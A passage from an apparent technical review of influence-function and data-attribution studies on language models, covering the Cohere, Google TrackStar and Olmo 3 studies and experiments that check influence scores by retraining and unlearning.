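Experiments that remove code can answer that question more directly. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, pretrained models on a 10-trillion-token corpus with and without standalone code, replacing the code with more of everything else. Including the code lowered performance on mathematical benchmarks by 14% overall. The harm was greatest on difficult problems and small on school-level ones, which are closer to the Cohere queries. Both versions of the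 corpus included documents that mix code with explanations, and Zhao and colleagues argue that these documents account for much of the benefit others had credited to code. This fits the high rank of StackExchange, where most code comes with an explanation.

### Comparison with Anthropic's findings

The Cohere study supports Anthropic's finding that influence is spread over many texts. It also found differences between its two models, but these are harder to interpret.

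For the 36 prompts that both models received, the average correlation between a document's influence on the smaller model and on the larger one was 0.02. The highest was only 0.19, for a prompt about the capital of Belgium, even though both models gave exactly the same answer. Ruis and colleagues connect this to Anthropic's finding that larger models draw on more abstractly related texts.

However, size may not be the cause. Lee and colleagues compared models of the same size, changing only the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, and found correlations of at most 0.09 between the models' rankings of the same documents. Their models were tiny and their attribution method was different, but the result suggests that individual rankings may differ between any two training runs. Comparing two 7-billion-parameter models trained separately on the same data would test this at Cohere's scale.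 In both studies, the kinds of documents that mattered were more stable than the individual rankings. In Cohere's, six of the documents with slope procedures were in the top 100 for both models.

Among the 50,000 most influential documents for each shared prompt, the larger model's scores per nat were also higher, averaging 1.9 times the smaller model's for factual prompts and 1.3 times for slope prompts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the larger model learns more from each relevant document.

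None of these results measures abstraction. The slope documents share vocabulary with the queries as well as a method, and the study has no model as small as Anthropic's 810-million-parameter one, where matches of wording dominated. The researchers did not test word order, role-play or the contributions of different layers. They found answers to factual questions in Portuguese, French and Spanish documents 8 times for the smaller model and 4 times for the larger one. But they noticed these only when a keyword happened to match, so the counts are weak evidence of how transfer between languages changes with model size.

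Like Anthropic, Cohere's team left out the influence of fine-tuning data. Outsiders can study fine-tuning more easily than pretraining, because they can fine-tune an open-weight model on a public dataset small enough to scan in full. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) did this with EK-FAC for Llama 3 models of 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 7 billion, on one type of server with eight GPUs.

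## Google's search of a whole public corpus for an 8-billion-parameter model

Anthropic and Cohere each searched a sample of a private corpus, so a text missing from their lists may not have been in the sample. Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided this problem by searching a whole corpus. They trained models of 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of English web pages. For the largest model, they scored all 365 million passages in C4, about 160 billion tokens, without keyword filtering. They published the work in 2024 as *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2025.

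The study also used far more queries than Anthropic's few dozen. Its main experiments cover 5,415 facts, enough to report averages instead of examples. But they cover only facts, so they can't test what Anthropic found about role-play or reasoning.

### How TrackStar scores a text

The team's method, TrackStar, turns every query and every training text into a list of 65,536 numbers and compares the lists. It has five steps:

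1. Compute the gradient of the loss, summed over the tokens. For a query, only the tokens of the answer count. The gradient covers every weight except the token embeddings, so it includes the attention layers that Anthropic and Cohere left out.
2. Divide each number in the gradient by √V, where V is the typical squared gradient for that parameter. The optimizer already keeps this estimate during training. The division stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating the comparison, and amounts to a curvature correction that uses only the diagonal of the matrix.
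3. Compress the result by random projection, in the same two-sided way as LoGra. The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, which the researchers grouped into eight blocks of four. They compressed the attention and MLP weights of each block separately, to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, which makes 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 in total.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a curvature matrix estimated from the compressed gradients.
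5. Divide the list by its own length.

For a text or query z, with P as the random projection, the first four steps give

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

The score is the cosine similarity between the text's G and the query's G.

The fourth step contains the main new idea. The queries are prompts built from templates, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and the researchers found that texts imitating the template kept ranking highly for many different facts. They therefore mixed two curvature matrices, one from the training texts and one from the queries:

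R = λR_query + (1 − λ)R_train

Directions that all the queries share have high curvature in R_query, so the correction shrinks them. The researchers set λ to 0.99 for C4, which reduced the weight of roughly 1,000 of the 65,536 directions. The correction works well with thousands of similar queries. For a single conversation, such as Anthropic's shutdown query, somebody would have to decide which features to ignore, and the researchers say this choice is somewhat subjective.

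The fifth step matters most for accuracy. Suppose a query's list is (1, 0), a long, rambling text has (3, 9) and a short, relevant one has (1, 0.2). With the plain dot product, the long text scores 3 and the short one scores 1. After normalization, the long text scores 0.32 and the short one scores 0.98.

Normalization also changes what the score means. An EK-FAC score estimates how much the log-probability of an answer would rise, while a TrackStar score only ranks texts by how specifically they push towards the answer. TrackStar scores therefore can't test Anthropic's finding that influence is spread over many texts, because that finding depends on the size of the scores.

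The stored lists for C4 take up 87 terabytes, more than 100 times the size of the text. Once they exist, answering a new query is mostly a nearest-neighbour search for the stored lists most similar to the query's. Chang and colleagues compared each query with every text exactly, though approximate search would be faster. Longer lists would probably have improved the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the researchers ran into memory limits.

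### Stating a fact and influencing the model

The facts came from T-REx, a dataset that links facts to sentences in Wikipedia. Chang and colleagues sampled them by how often both parts of the fact appear together in C4, from fewer than 10 times to more than 100,000. The 8-billion-parameter model is weak by current standards and correctly completed only 32% of the facts in the wider dataset.

For each fact, the researchers checked whether the texts a method ranked highest state the fact and whether they influence the model. They measured influence by "tail-patching", in which they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved text and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

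They ran both tests twice, first on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then on all of C4. The Wikipedia sentences had annotations showing which ones state each fact. For C4, a separate language model judged whether a passage supports the fact. The baselines, which don't use the model under study, were BM25 and Gecko, a Google model that compares texts by meaning.

| Method | Wikipedia: facts with a supporting text in the top 10 | Wikipedia: average rise in probability | C4: facts with a supporting text in the top 10 | C4: average rise in probability |
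|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41 points | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 79.4% | 0.31 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90 | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| Sentences annotated as stating the fact | – | 0.52 | – | – |

The baselines were much better at finding texts that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar found raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much. Rewording the prompts did not change either result.

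In the last row, even sentences known to state the fact helped the model less than the texts TrackStar chose, many of which don't state it. One reason may be that the model has already learned many of these facts, so another statement of them has little effect. Word order may also matter. "Paris is the birthplace of Jacques-Louis David" states where the painter was born, but if Grosse and colleagues are right, it would do little to help a model complete "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of". Chang and colleagues did not test this.

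Tail-patching favours gradient methods, because a single training step follows the gradient, which BM25 doesn't use. Even so, TRAK, an older gradient method, scored slightly below zero. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) compared tail-patching with full retraining for several methods, including BM25 and TrackStar, and concluded that tail-patching is a meaningful substitute for retraining. In *LoRIF* (2026), a method that compares a model's internal states also found texts that looked relevant but affected the model much less than those found by gradient methods.

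TRAK's failure also shows that small tests can mislead. When the researchers gave it only 300 wrong candidates per fact, as earlier studies had, it did well, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. This measure averages 1 divided by the position of the first text that states the fact, so a perfect score is 1. When TRAK had to search 19.6 million sentences, its score fell to 0.001.

The full search helps to interpret Cohere's study, in which many factual answers were missing from the top documents, perhaps because the sample didn't contain them. In Google's search, BM25 found a supporting passage for 84.5% of facts and TrackStar for 51.5%. So for at least 33% of the facts, the corpus contained a supporting passage but TrackStar's top ten did not. An answer can therefore be missing from the top of an influence ranking even when the search covers all of the model's training text.

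### What the influential texts contain

For facts that appear between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten texts state the fact. Another 40% mention at least part of one of the two names involved. Across all the facts, 62% of the texts contain at least part of the answer.

Some of the texts that don't state the fact suggest how the model might guess. For the prompt about where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top text was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopia. For a Dutch poet's native language, it was a page saying that he was born in Amsterdam. For the person Disneyland is named after, it was a passage saying that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which describes the same kind of relationship with different names.

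Other texts seem to be noise. The top text for a query about the city where Cadillac was formed was a description of a comics podcast. Long texts that repeat a phrase can also score highly because their gradients add up over many tokens.

The share of texts that state the fact falls again for the most common facts. Chang and colleagues think this is partly because the model learned them early, so their gradients are small by the end of training. The log-odds loss that helped in Yu and colleagues' tests is meant to fix this. Chang and colleagues also tried a log-odds version and saw almost no change, but they multiplied the gradients by a factor that turns them back into those of the ordinary loss. So the two results are compatible, and TrackStar might trail BM25 by less with the newer loss.

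### Influence and model size

Chang and colleagues compared the three model sizes using the Wikipedia sentences, not C4. The texts TrackStar ranked highest stated the fact more often for larger models, and more often as training went on. All three models saw the same data in the same order, so the data can't explain the difference between sizes. They conclude that more capable models rely more on texts that support a fact.

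Compression probably can't explain it either, because all the models had lists of the same length and the largest would have gained most from longer lists. It also isn't simply that larger models know more of the answers, because in the 8-billion-parameter model, TrackStar found supporting sentences slightly more easily for facts the model got wrong than for facts it got right.

Google's larger models relied on texts that say exactly what the query says, while Anthropic found that larger models generalize more abstractly, relying on texts that share only a theme with the query. Both results could reflect the same trend if larger models respond more to what a text means and less to which words it contains. For a conversation about being shut down, a text with a similar meaning might be a story about a lonely computer. For a question about where someone was born, the closest text in meaning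 is one that says where they were born.

This reading is plausible but unproven. Chang and colleagues didn't break down the smaller models' texts by type, so it isn't clear that those models relied on matching names. They also didn't measure how many words the texts share with the query, and a sentence that states a fact usually contains the same names as a query about it.

The harder conflict is over factual queries, for which Grosse and colleagues often found the necessary information in the top 100 texts at every model size. There are at least three possible explanations:

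- Google's measure is more sensitive. If the first supporting text moves from 20th place to 2nd, its reciprocal rank rises from 0.05 to 0.5, but it was in the top 100 all along.
- Anthropic's factual queries were about common knowledge, such as what water is made of. Google's included obscure facts, for which a small model is more likely to guess from a name.
- Google's smallest model has 154 million parameters, less than a fifth of the size of Anthropic's smallest. Some of the change may happen below the range that Anthropic studied.

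Sindlinger and colleagues suggest a similar distinction for grammar. For rules that depend on sentence structure, such as which noun "herself" refers to, influence functions found more related texts as their small models increased in size. They expect less change for rules that a model can learn as a simple word pattern. The effect of model size may therefore depend on how much a model can learn from wording alone.

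Google's study therefore neither contradicts nor confirms Anthropic's claim about abstraction. A direct test would need queries for which the texts closest in meaning are not the ones closest in wording.

### What outsiders can rerun

Anyone can download C4 and repeat the BM25 search, and Ai2's *data search analysis exploration* page lists free tools for searching the corpus by keyword. They can use Bergson for the TrackStar calculation, as HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026) does to study Dolma 3.

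Chang and colleagues also released the top C4 passages for the 8-billion-parameter model, with a website for browsing them. By their counts, these cover about 12,300 queries:

| Task | Queries | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| True facts | 5,415 | 32.4% on the wider dataset |
| The model's own wrong answers to factual prompts | 966 | – |
| Everyday cause and effect, and physical common sense | 2,238 | 80.3% and 78.3% (guessing gives 50%) |
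| Arithmetic word problems | 1,492 | 1.6% |
| Simple sums | 2,000 | 9.7% |
| Story summaries in 50 genres | 200 | – |

The story summaries are the closest to Anthropic's more abstract queries, and outsiders could check whether their influential texts share a theme or only words. The arithmetic results are less useful. Those queries trace influence on the correct answer, which the model rarely gives, so they can't show where a working ability came from.

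The released passages come from only one model, so outsiders can't use them to test the effect of model size. The paper's list of released material doesn't include the models' weights or the 87-terabyte index, and without the weights outsiders can't repeat the tail-patching on the same models.

However, outsiders could train similar models, since the paper gives the architecture and the main training settings. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, one GPU that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 11 days to train the smallest model on two passes over C4, 74 days for the middle one and 590 for the largest. The index of Wikipedia sentences used for the size comparison would need only about 5 terabytes. A university group could therefore check the trend between the two smaller models and measure shared wording at the same time.

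## Tracing Olmo 3's abilities through the Dolma 3 corpus

Cohere and Google studied models they had trained themselves. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Riedl and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and its training data, Dolma 3, both of which anyone can download. They asked which kinds of text support the model's ability to reason about people, and which support its scientific reasoning and knowledge. This appears to be the largest attribution study that outsiders have run on a public corpus.

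The team came from Georgia Tech, EleutherAI and other institutions. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), they chose Olmo 3 because influence scores are useful here only if the model trained on the documents.

### Sampling the corpus

Ai2 repeated higher-quality documents in the training mix, so its 3.87 billion entries contain only 1.26 billion different documents. Matlin and colleagues removed the repeats and used automatic classifiers to sort 1.1 billion documents into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics (such as health or literature) and 24 formats (such as news articles or question-and-answer forums). They sampled 10,000 documents from each group, or all of them in the 17 groups that had fewer, for a total of 5,678,621.

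| Study | Model parameters | Texts scanned | Tokens scanned | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.8 to 52 billion | At least 10 million in most experiments | About 5 billion | A few dozen |
| Cohere | 7 and 35 billion | 5 million | 2.5 billion | 100 per model |
| Google | 8 billion | 365 million | 160 billion | 5,415 facts |
| Olmo 3 study | 7 billion | 5.7 million | Up to 10.5 billion | 17,267 questions, averaged into four |

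The sample contains about twice as much text as Anthropic's scans, but the team may not have scanned all of it. The documents average about 1,850 tokens, and the paper lists a 1,024-token limit with truncation switched on. If the software cut each document to that length, it scanned at most 5.8 billion tokens, about as many as Anthropic did.

Equal samples let the team compare groups whose sizes differ by a factor of more than 100,000, but the sample doesn't reflect the mix of text the model was trained on. It also leaves out the code, mathematics and reference collections, which the team did not sort into groups. This omission matters for the science benchmarks because Cohere's study found that code and StackExchange pages ranked highly for maths problems.

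### Four benchmarks, four profiles

The queries came from four sets of multiple-choice questions, chosen to separate the subject from the type of ability:

| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA, about everyday social situations (10,000 questions) | MMLU social sciences (3,077) |
| Science | ARC-Challenge (1,172) | MMLU STEM (3,018) |

For each benchmark, the team averaged the gradients of all the questions into one and scored every document against it with TrackStar, using EleutherAI's Bergson software. They then averaged the scores within each group and converted the averages to z-scores, which show how many standard deviations each group is above or below the average group. This gave each benchmark a profile of 576 numbers.

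Matlin and colleagues averaged because they found the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret, but a group's average doesn't show whether a few documents or thousands produced it. Averaging the questions may also work against TrackStar's curvature correction, which reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common, because the study is about what they have in common.

The project took the equivalent of about 37,000 hours on one Nvidia H200 GPU. Computing the document gradients took 20,000 hours, sorting the documents 8,000 and the unlearning tests 6,000. Much of this computing time may be avoidable. Liu and colleagues' compressed EK-FAC software would process 10.5 billion tokens in about 270 GPU-hours at the speed they report for a 7-billion-parameter model.

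### One small group with a large effect

SocialIQA's profile correlated with those of the other three benchmarks at only 0.06, 0.09 and 0.22, while the other three correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86. A figure caption in the paper's first version gives the bottom of that range as 0.53, which fits the paper's other statistics better. Technical documentation had the most positive influence on the other three benchmarks. For SocialIQA, the highest-scoring formats were customer support, documentation and FAQ pages.

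Much of this difference comes from one group, the customer-support pages about literature, which the paper describes as book-club questions and answers. These pages average 245 words. Their z-score was +16.0 for SocialIQA and negative for the other benchmarks.

The published numbers are enough to work out how much this group matters. The squares of a benchmark's 576 z-scores add up to 576, and 16² is 256, so one group accounts for 44% of the variation in SocialIQA's profile. Leaving it out would raise all three correlations:

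| Benchmark | Z-score of the group | Correlation with SocialIQA | Correlation without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU social sciences | −7.3 | 0.06 | About 0.37 |
| ARC-Challenge | −1.9 | 0.22 | About 0.37 |
| MMLU STEM | −5.8 | 0.09 | About 0.35 |

SocialIQA would still differ from the other benchmarks, as Matlin and colleagues argue, but by less. The group also accounts for most of the apparent importance of customer support as a format, contributing 0.67 of that format's average z-score of 1.07 for SocialIQA over 24 topics.

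The same applies to the finding that the split between social and science questions is sharper for reasoning than for knowledge. The largest topic gap was 0.91 for the reasoning benchmarks and 0.63 for the knowledge benchmarks. But the 0.91 is for literature and comes mostly from the same group, and the next-largest gap for reasoning is 0.67.

Ai2's article describes the text that supports SocialIQA as "narrative, interpersonal writing", but the evidence is better for "interpersonal" than for "narrative". Pages about social life and question-and-answer forums scored higher for SocialIQA than for the other benchmarks. Scores for creative writing, which includes stories and novel chapters, did not clearly differ between SocialIQA and the other benchmarks. The study is therefore not good evidence that models learn about people from fiction.

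A group of documents can have a high score but teach the model little if the group is small. Dolma 3 has only about 34,000 customer-support pages about literature, out of 1.1 billion classified documents. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the groups by the amount of text each had in the corpus, technical pages and tutorials contributed most to SocialIQA.

It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for social reasoning in general. The team scored the same documents against other tests, including ToMBench, which covers beliefs, hints and social blunders. Of the 20 groups with the most influence on ToMBench, 19 were documentation, academic writing, legal notices or structured data, and the other was the customer-support group. ToMBench's profile therefore looks more like those of the science and knowledge benchmarks than like SocialIQA's.

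### Making the model forget

To check whether high-scoring documents matter, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents while keeping its other abilities. Each training step follows

g_retain / |g_retain| − g_forget / |g_forget|

where g_forget is the gradient of the loss on the documents to forget and g_retain is the gradient on documents from other topics. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to this difference, so the loss falls on the retained documents and rises on the forgotten ones. Dividing each gradient by its length keeps either from dominating. The training stopped when the model predicted the chosen documents as badly as the original model predicted scrambled versions of them.

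For each topic and benchmark, the team made the model forget the 200 documents with the most influence on that benchmark. They compared the loss in accuracy with the loss from forgetting random documents on the same topic. They ran each comparison three times, which gave 72 pairs per benchmark. The results page on the group's Hugging Face account, HCAI-Lab, lists 1,000 random documents, while the paper's first version describes sets of equal size.

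| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Median extra loss from forgetting influential documents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 points | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The method passed this test clearly on one of the four benchmarks. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting the influential documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones.

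One possible reason SocialIQA stands out is that its score is easier to damage, regardless of where the ability came from. In a separate check, the team made the model forget documents chosen for their influence on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by 0.3 points on average, but accuracy on SocialIQA fell by 1.8. The main test compared influential documents only with random ones, so it doesn't show whether documents chosen for a different benchmark would have hurt SocialIQA as much.

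The other is that the unlearning modified only the attention layers, through small add-on matrices. If factual knowledge is stored mainly in the MLP layers, as Grosse and colleagues assumed, this kind of unlearning would have trouble removing it, which could explain why the MMLU scores barely changed.

Influence scores also did not predict the results of a test on ToMBench. Making the model forget documents about social life cut its accuracy on questions about hints, social blunders and strange stories by 24 points more than a control did, while making it forget documents about science had almost no effect. Yet social life ranked only in the middle of the 24 topics by influence, and across all the topics, the correlation between a topic's influence and the damage from forgetting it was about zero. Matlin and colleagues therefore base their conclusion about ToMBench on the unlearning alone.

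Unlearning is also a poor substitute for retraining. Omitting 200 documents from a corpus of more than a billion would hardly change a model, so a loss of accuracy after unlearning them can't measure what they contributed in pretraining. It shows that pushing the model away from these documents also pushes it away from correct answers, which is close to what an influence score estimates.

In August 2026, the team added replications on two other 7-billion-parameter models with public training data. Comma v0.1 was trained on the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and DCLM-Baseline was trained on filtered web pages. According to the revised abstract, the unlearning result held on both models, but the map of which text supports which ability was specific to each model and its data. The customer-support finding may therefore apply only to Olmo 3 and Dolma 3.

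### When the answers come from a fine-tuned model

Matlin and colleagues computed the document gradients on the base version of Olmo 3, which has only been pretrained, and the question gradients on the fine-tuned Instruct version, which follows test instructions more reliably. Ruis and colleagues had done the same at Cohere. The approach is practical, but the influence formula assumes that both gradients come from the same parameters. The unlearning test used the base model, which adds to the mismatch.

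*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that covers both pretraining and fine-tuning. Extra weight on a pretraining text shifts the pretrained parameters by some amount, Δ_pt, and the formula has to account for how much of that shift remains after fine-tuning.

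To answer it, they assume that fine-tuning minimizes the loss on the fine-tuning data plus a penalty, α/2 times the squared distance from the pretrained parameters. If the starting point moves by Δ_pt, the fine-tuned parameters then move by

Δ_ft = α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹ Δ_pt

where H_ft is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Where the fine-tuning data hold a parameter firmly in place, little of the original shift survives. Substituting the influence formula for Δ_pt, and dropping the constant α because it doesn't change the ranking, gives

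influence = q · (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ g

Here q comes from the fine-tuned model, and H_pt and g come from the pretrained one. In the earlier two-parameter example, text A had an influence of 0.5 through the first parameter and text B had 2 through the second. Suppose the fine-tuning loss has a curvature of 0 in the first parameter and 9 in the second, and α is 1. Each influence is divided by the curvature plus α, so text A keeps its 0.5 while text B falls to 0.2, which reverses their ranking.

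The Cohere and Olmo 3 studies in effect replace the fine-tuning term with the identity matrix, which treats fine-tuning as preserving every direction equally. Ai2 publishes Olmo 3's training data, so outsiders could in principle estimate the matrix these studies omit.

The formula assumes that fine-tuning moves the parameters only a short distance. Bao and colleagues checked this on two pairs of models and found that the distance was at most 8% of the size of the pretrained weights. They then tested the formula on BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, by searching for sentences that state a fact the model was asked about. With little damping, the two-stage formula found them more often than the ordinary influence formula or BM25 did. With more damping, the advantage mostly disappeared. Even the best results were far from perfect. The advantage over BM25 also conflicts with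 Google's much larger search, in which BM25 was far better at finding supporting text.

They also tried the method on Dolly, a 3-billion-parameter assistant built by fine-tuning a Pythia model that had been pretrained on the Pile. Asked where fortune cookies come from, Dolly wrongly answered China. The article that most influenced this answer correctly said that fortune cookies are not a tradition in China and that bakers in Kyoto made a similar cookie in the 19th century.

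This is a weak test of the formula. Bao and colleagues searched only the Wikipedia part of the Pile, and computed influence only for articles similar in meaning to the question. An article about fortune cookies was therefore likely to come first whatever the formula, and the search left out any web pages that simply state that the cookies are Chinese.

One of their side experiments bears on Anthropic's decision to score only the MLP weights. In a model with about 1.6 million parameters, the attention layers had 25% of the weights under study but only 14.5% of the influence. Leaving out the attention layers noticeably lowered the correlation with a more exact calculation, from 0.61 to 0.52.

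### What the Olmo 3 study adds to Anthropic's findings

The study somewhat supports the idea that influential texts share a theme with the query, since pages of advice and conversation helped with questions about people. But the texts may just be worded like the questions. The customer-support pages about literature use "you" and related words about three times as often as the whole corpus, and first-person words over one and a half times as often. The study did not measure how much wording the influential documents share with the benchmark questions.

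It provides little evidence about whether influence is spread over many texts, because neither TrackStar scores nor group averages can show this. Single-document scores are noisy, which could be because each text has a tiny influence or because the method is inaccurate.

The study can't test whether influence becomes more abstract as models grow, because all three models have about 7 billion parameters. The benchmarks are also very different from the behaviour Anthropic most wanted to study, such as role-play in large models.

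*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, which would allow a test of how model size affects the results. At the Olmo 3 study's speed per parameter, computing the document gradients for the largest model would take about 90,000 GPU-hours, though faster software should greatly reduce this.

Outsiders don't need to repeat the calculation for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, because HCAI-Lab lists the scores of individual documents among its public files. Anyone could read the highest-ranked documents and judge whether they share the questions' ideas or only their wording.

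## Checking influence scores by retraining without the data

The Olmo 3 team used unlearning as a substitute for retraining its model without chosen documents. Researchers who work with much smaller models can delete documents from the corpus, train a second model and compare it with the first.

Grosse and colleagues called retraining "prohibitively expensive" for their models, but small models can be retrained with a manageable amount of compute. In 2026, three groups of researchers trained models with 67 million to about 350 million parameters to measure what the models had learned from particular texts. The project that used the most compute took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

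### Changing a single text

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the effect of one passage directly. They trained 32 copies of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Each of eight random seeds had four versions, which were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, they replaced one of the 256 texts in the batch for three of the versions. The new text contained a 194-token passage, which was about a real person in one version, about an invented person in another, and random characters in the third. The fourth kept the original text.

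The models learned the passage from this one exposure and then forgot it. Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two prose passages predicted it better than models that had seen the other, with a loss about 0.04 lower. This held for all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could not detect a difference. For the invented person, their test would probably have detected the effect if it had stayed at its early size.

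The change did shift the weights. The distance between a changed model and its unchanged counterpart ended up at 44% of the distance between two models trained from different seeds. But random characters shifted the weights as far as fluent prose did, so the size of the shift didn't depend on what the passage contained.

The experiment covers only two prose passages, both inserted early in training. The effect of a text inserted near the end would have had less time to fade. Still, the experiment shows that one text's contribution to a finished model is hard to measure, even with perfectly matched runs.

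Ordinary retraining is harder still, because the runs also differ by chance, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues emphasize. A rule of thumb from statistics shows the scale of the problem. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of σ, detecting an average difference of δ takes about

16 × (σ/δ)²

runs of each kind. If removing a text shifts the result by a hundredth of σ, one would need about 160,000 runs with the text and as many without it.

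Their solution is to define a text's influence as the change it makes to the range of models that training could produce. This can reveal effects that don't show up in the average. In a toy regression problem, removing one data point hardly moved the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should reduce this variation, and retraining without them did reduce it.

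Chance also affects the influence scores. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions and two other gradient methods, TRAK and TracIn, varied considerably when only the order of the training data changed.

This objection applies to Anthropic's study, which scored one trained model of each size, and is a good reason not to read much into which text ranked first for a query, such as the scene with Hal. It matters less for claims about the kind of text that ranks highly. If all of the top 20 texts for a small model share phrases with the query, the order of the training data is unlikely to be the reason.

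### Removing a grammatical rule or a fact

Deleting many related texts at once gives a stronger signal. Sindlinger and colleagues used this to test whether influence functions find the texts that taught a model something specific. Their method has three steps:

1. Split the corpus into sentences that contain a certain property, such as a grammatical construction, and sentences that don't.
2. Train one model on everything and another without the property. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
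3. Compute influence scores for those questions on the first model, and check whether the sentences with the property rank highest.

The researchers trained models with the GPT-2 small or GPT-2 medium architecture on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The grammar experiments used part of Common Corpus. For the experiments on facts, they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each influence scan covered about 5 million sentences.

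The grammar questions are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The researchers scored each training sentence by

contrast = influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect one

Suppose a training sentence about an injured boy has a score of 0.30 on the correct sentence and 0.29 on the incorrect one. Its contrast is only 0.01 because it helps both almost equally. A sentence containing "he taught himself" might score 0.20 and 0.05, and its contrast of 0.15 would rank it much higher.

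The table shows results for the models trained on the most data. The fourth column gives the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property, for the best of three influence methods.

| Property | Accuracy with it in the data | Accuracy without it | Top 10 with the property | Keyword search (BM25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | Up to 86% | Worse |
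| Words like "anymore" that need a negative | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% | Worse |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | Up to 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | Up to 26% | Worse |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the grammar questions and less than 1% on the facts. The deleted sentences mattered for grammar, because without them accuracy fell to about chance or below for every rule except "there".

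BM25 did perfectly on reflexives because the two test sentences differ only in a word like "himself", so the contrast picks out every sentence that contains it. The same contrast hurts BM25 on facts. When "Paris is in France" is compared with "Paris is in Germany", only the word "France" counts, so a sentence that mentions France alone does as well as one that mentions both Paris and France. BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, so its poor result here is consistent with its good result in Google's search.

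The results for facts are harder to interpret. The researchers deleted every sentence that named both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and for less common names they also deleted sentences that mentioned only one. Accuracy fell by only about three points. The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts, but its net loss was only about 100, so it must have gained about 160 others.

Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to interference. For example, once Warsaw is removed from the data, it no longer competes with Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained only one model on each dataset, so some of the gains and losses may be due to chance. They used the 261 lost facts to test the influence scores, and if the model lost a fact by chance, no method could find the texts responsible.

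### What the other influential sentences were

With a precision of 30%, the other 70% of the sentences can still be relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" also helps, since it links a boy with "his". Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the top-ranked grammar sentences without the property were related to it in this way.

For facts, they sorted the top ten sentences from the Wikipedia model into overlapping groups:

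- 66% named only one of the two entities.
- 19% named both.
- 22% had no main verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these mentioned a correct name.
- Between 4% and 9% stated the same relation about something else, such as the capital of Germany for a question about France.

The researchers blame the fragments without verbs on length normalization, which gives a single name in a very short sentence a lot of weight. Anthropic didn't normalize its scores by length, so its study doesn't have this problem. The large share of sentences naming one entity resembles Google's result for C4.

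Of the three influence methods, K-FAC was best on all four grammar rules, TrackStar was best on facts, and the dot product without curvature correction was the weakest. Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues, as Anthropic did, barely changed the results.

A side experiment is more relevant to Anthropic's work. It compared query batching, Anthropic's way of scoring many queries at once, with two versions of K-FAC that compress the gradients. The rank correlation between query batching and the other two was only 0.20 to 0.75, depending on the rule. Query batching was never the most precise method, but it was at most 6 points behind the best. The comparison covers only 16 pairs of sentences per rule, and nobody computed the exact scores, so we can't tell which version is closest to them. The disagreement between versions is another reason to trust the general character of Anthropic's lists more than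 their exact order.

### Removing the indirect evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues judged the related sentences by their content and did not test whether a model needs them. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran that test for 15 grammatical rules in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, to find out how a model learns a rule from sentences that don't contain the construction in question.

They trained five models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, with a different random starting point for each. For each rule, they used part of a set of test pairs to define the query and kept the rest for the final check. The loss for one pair was

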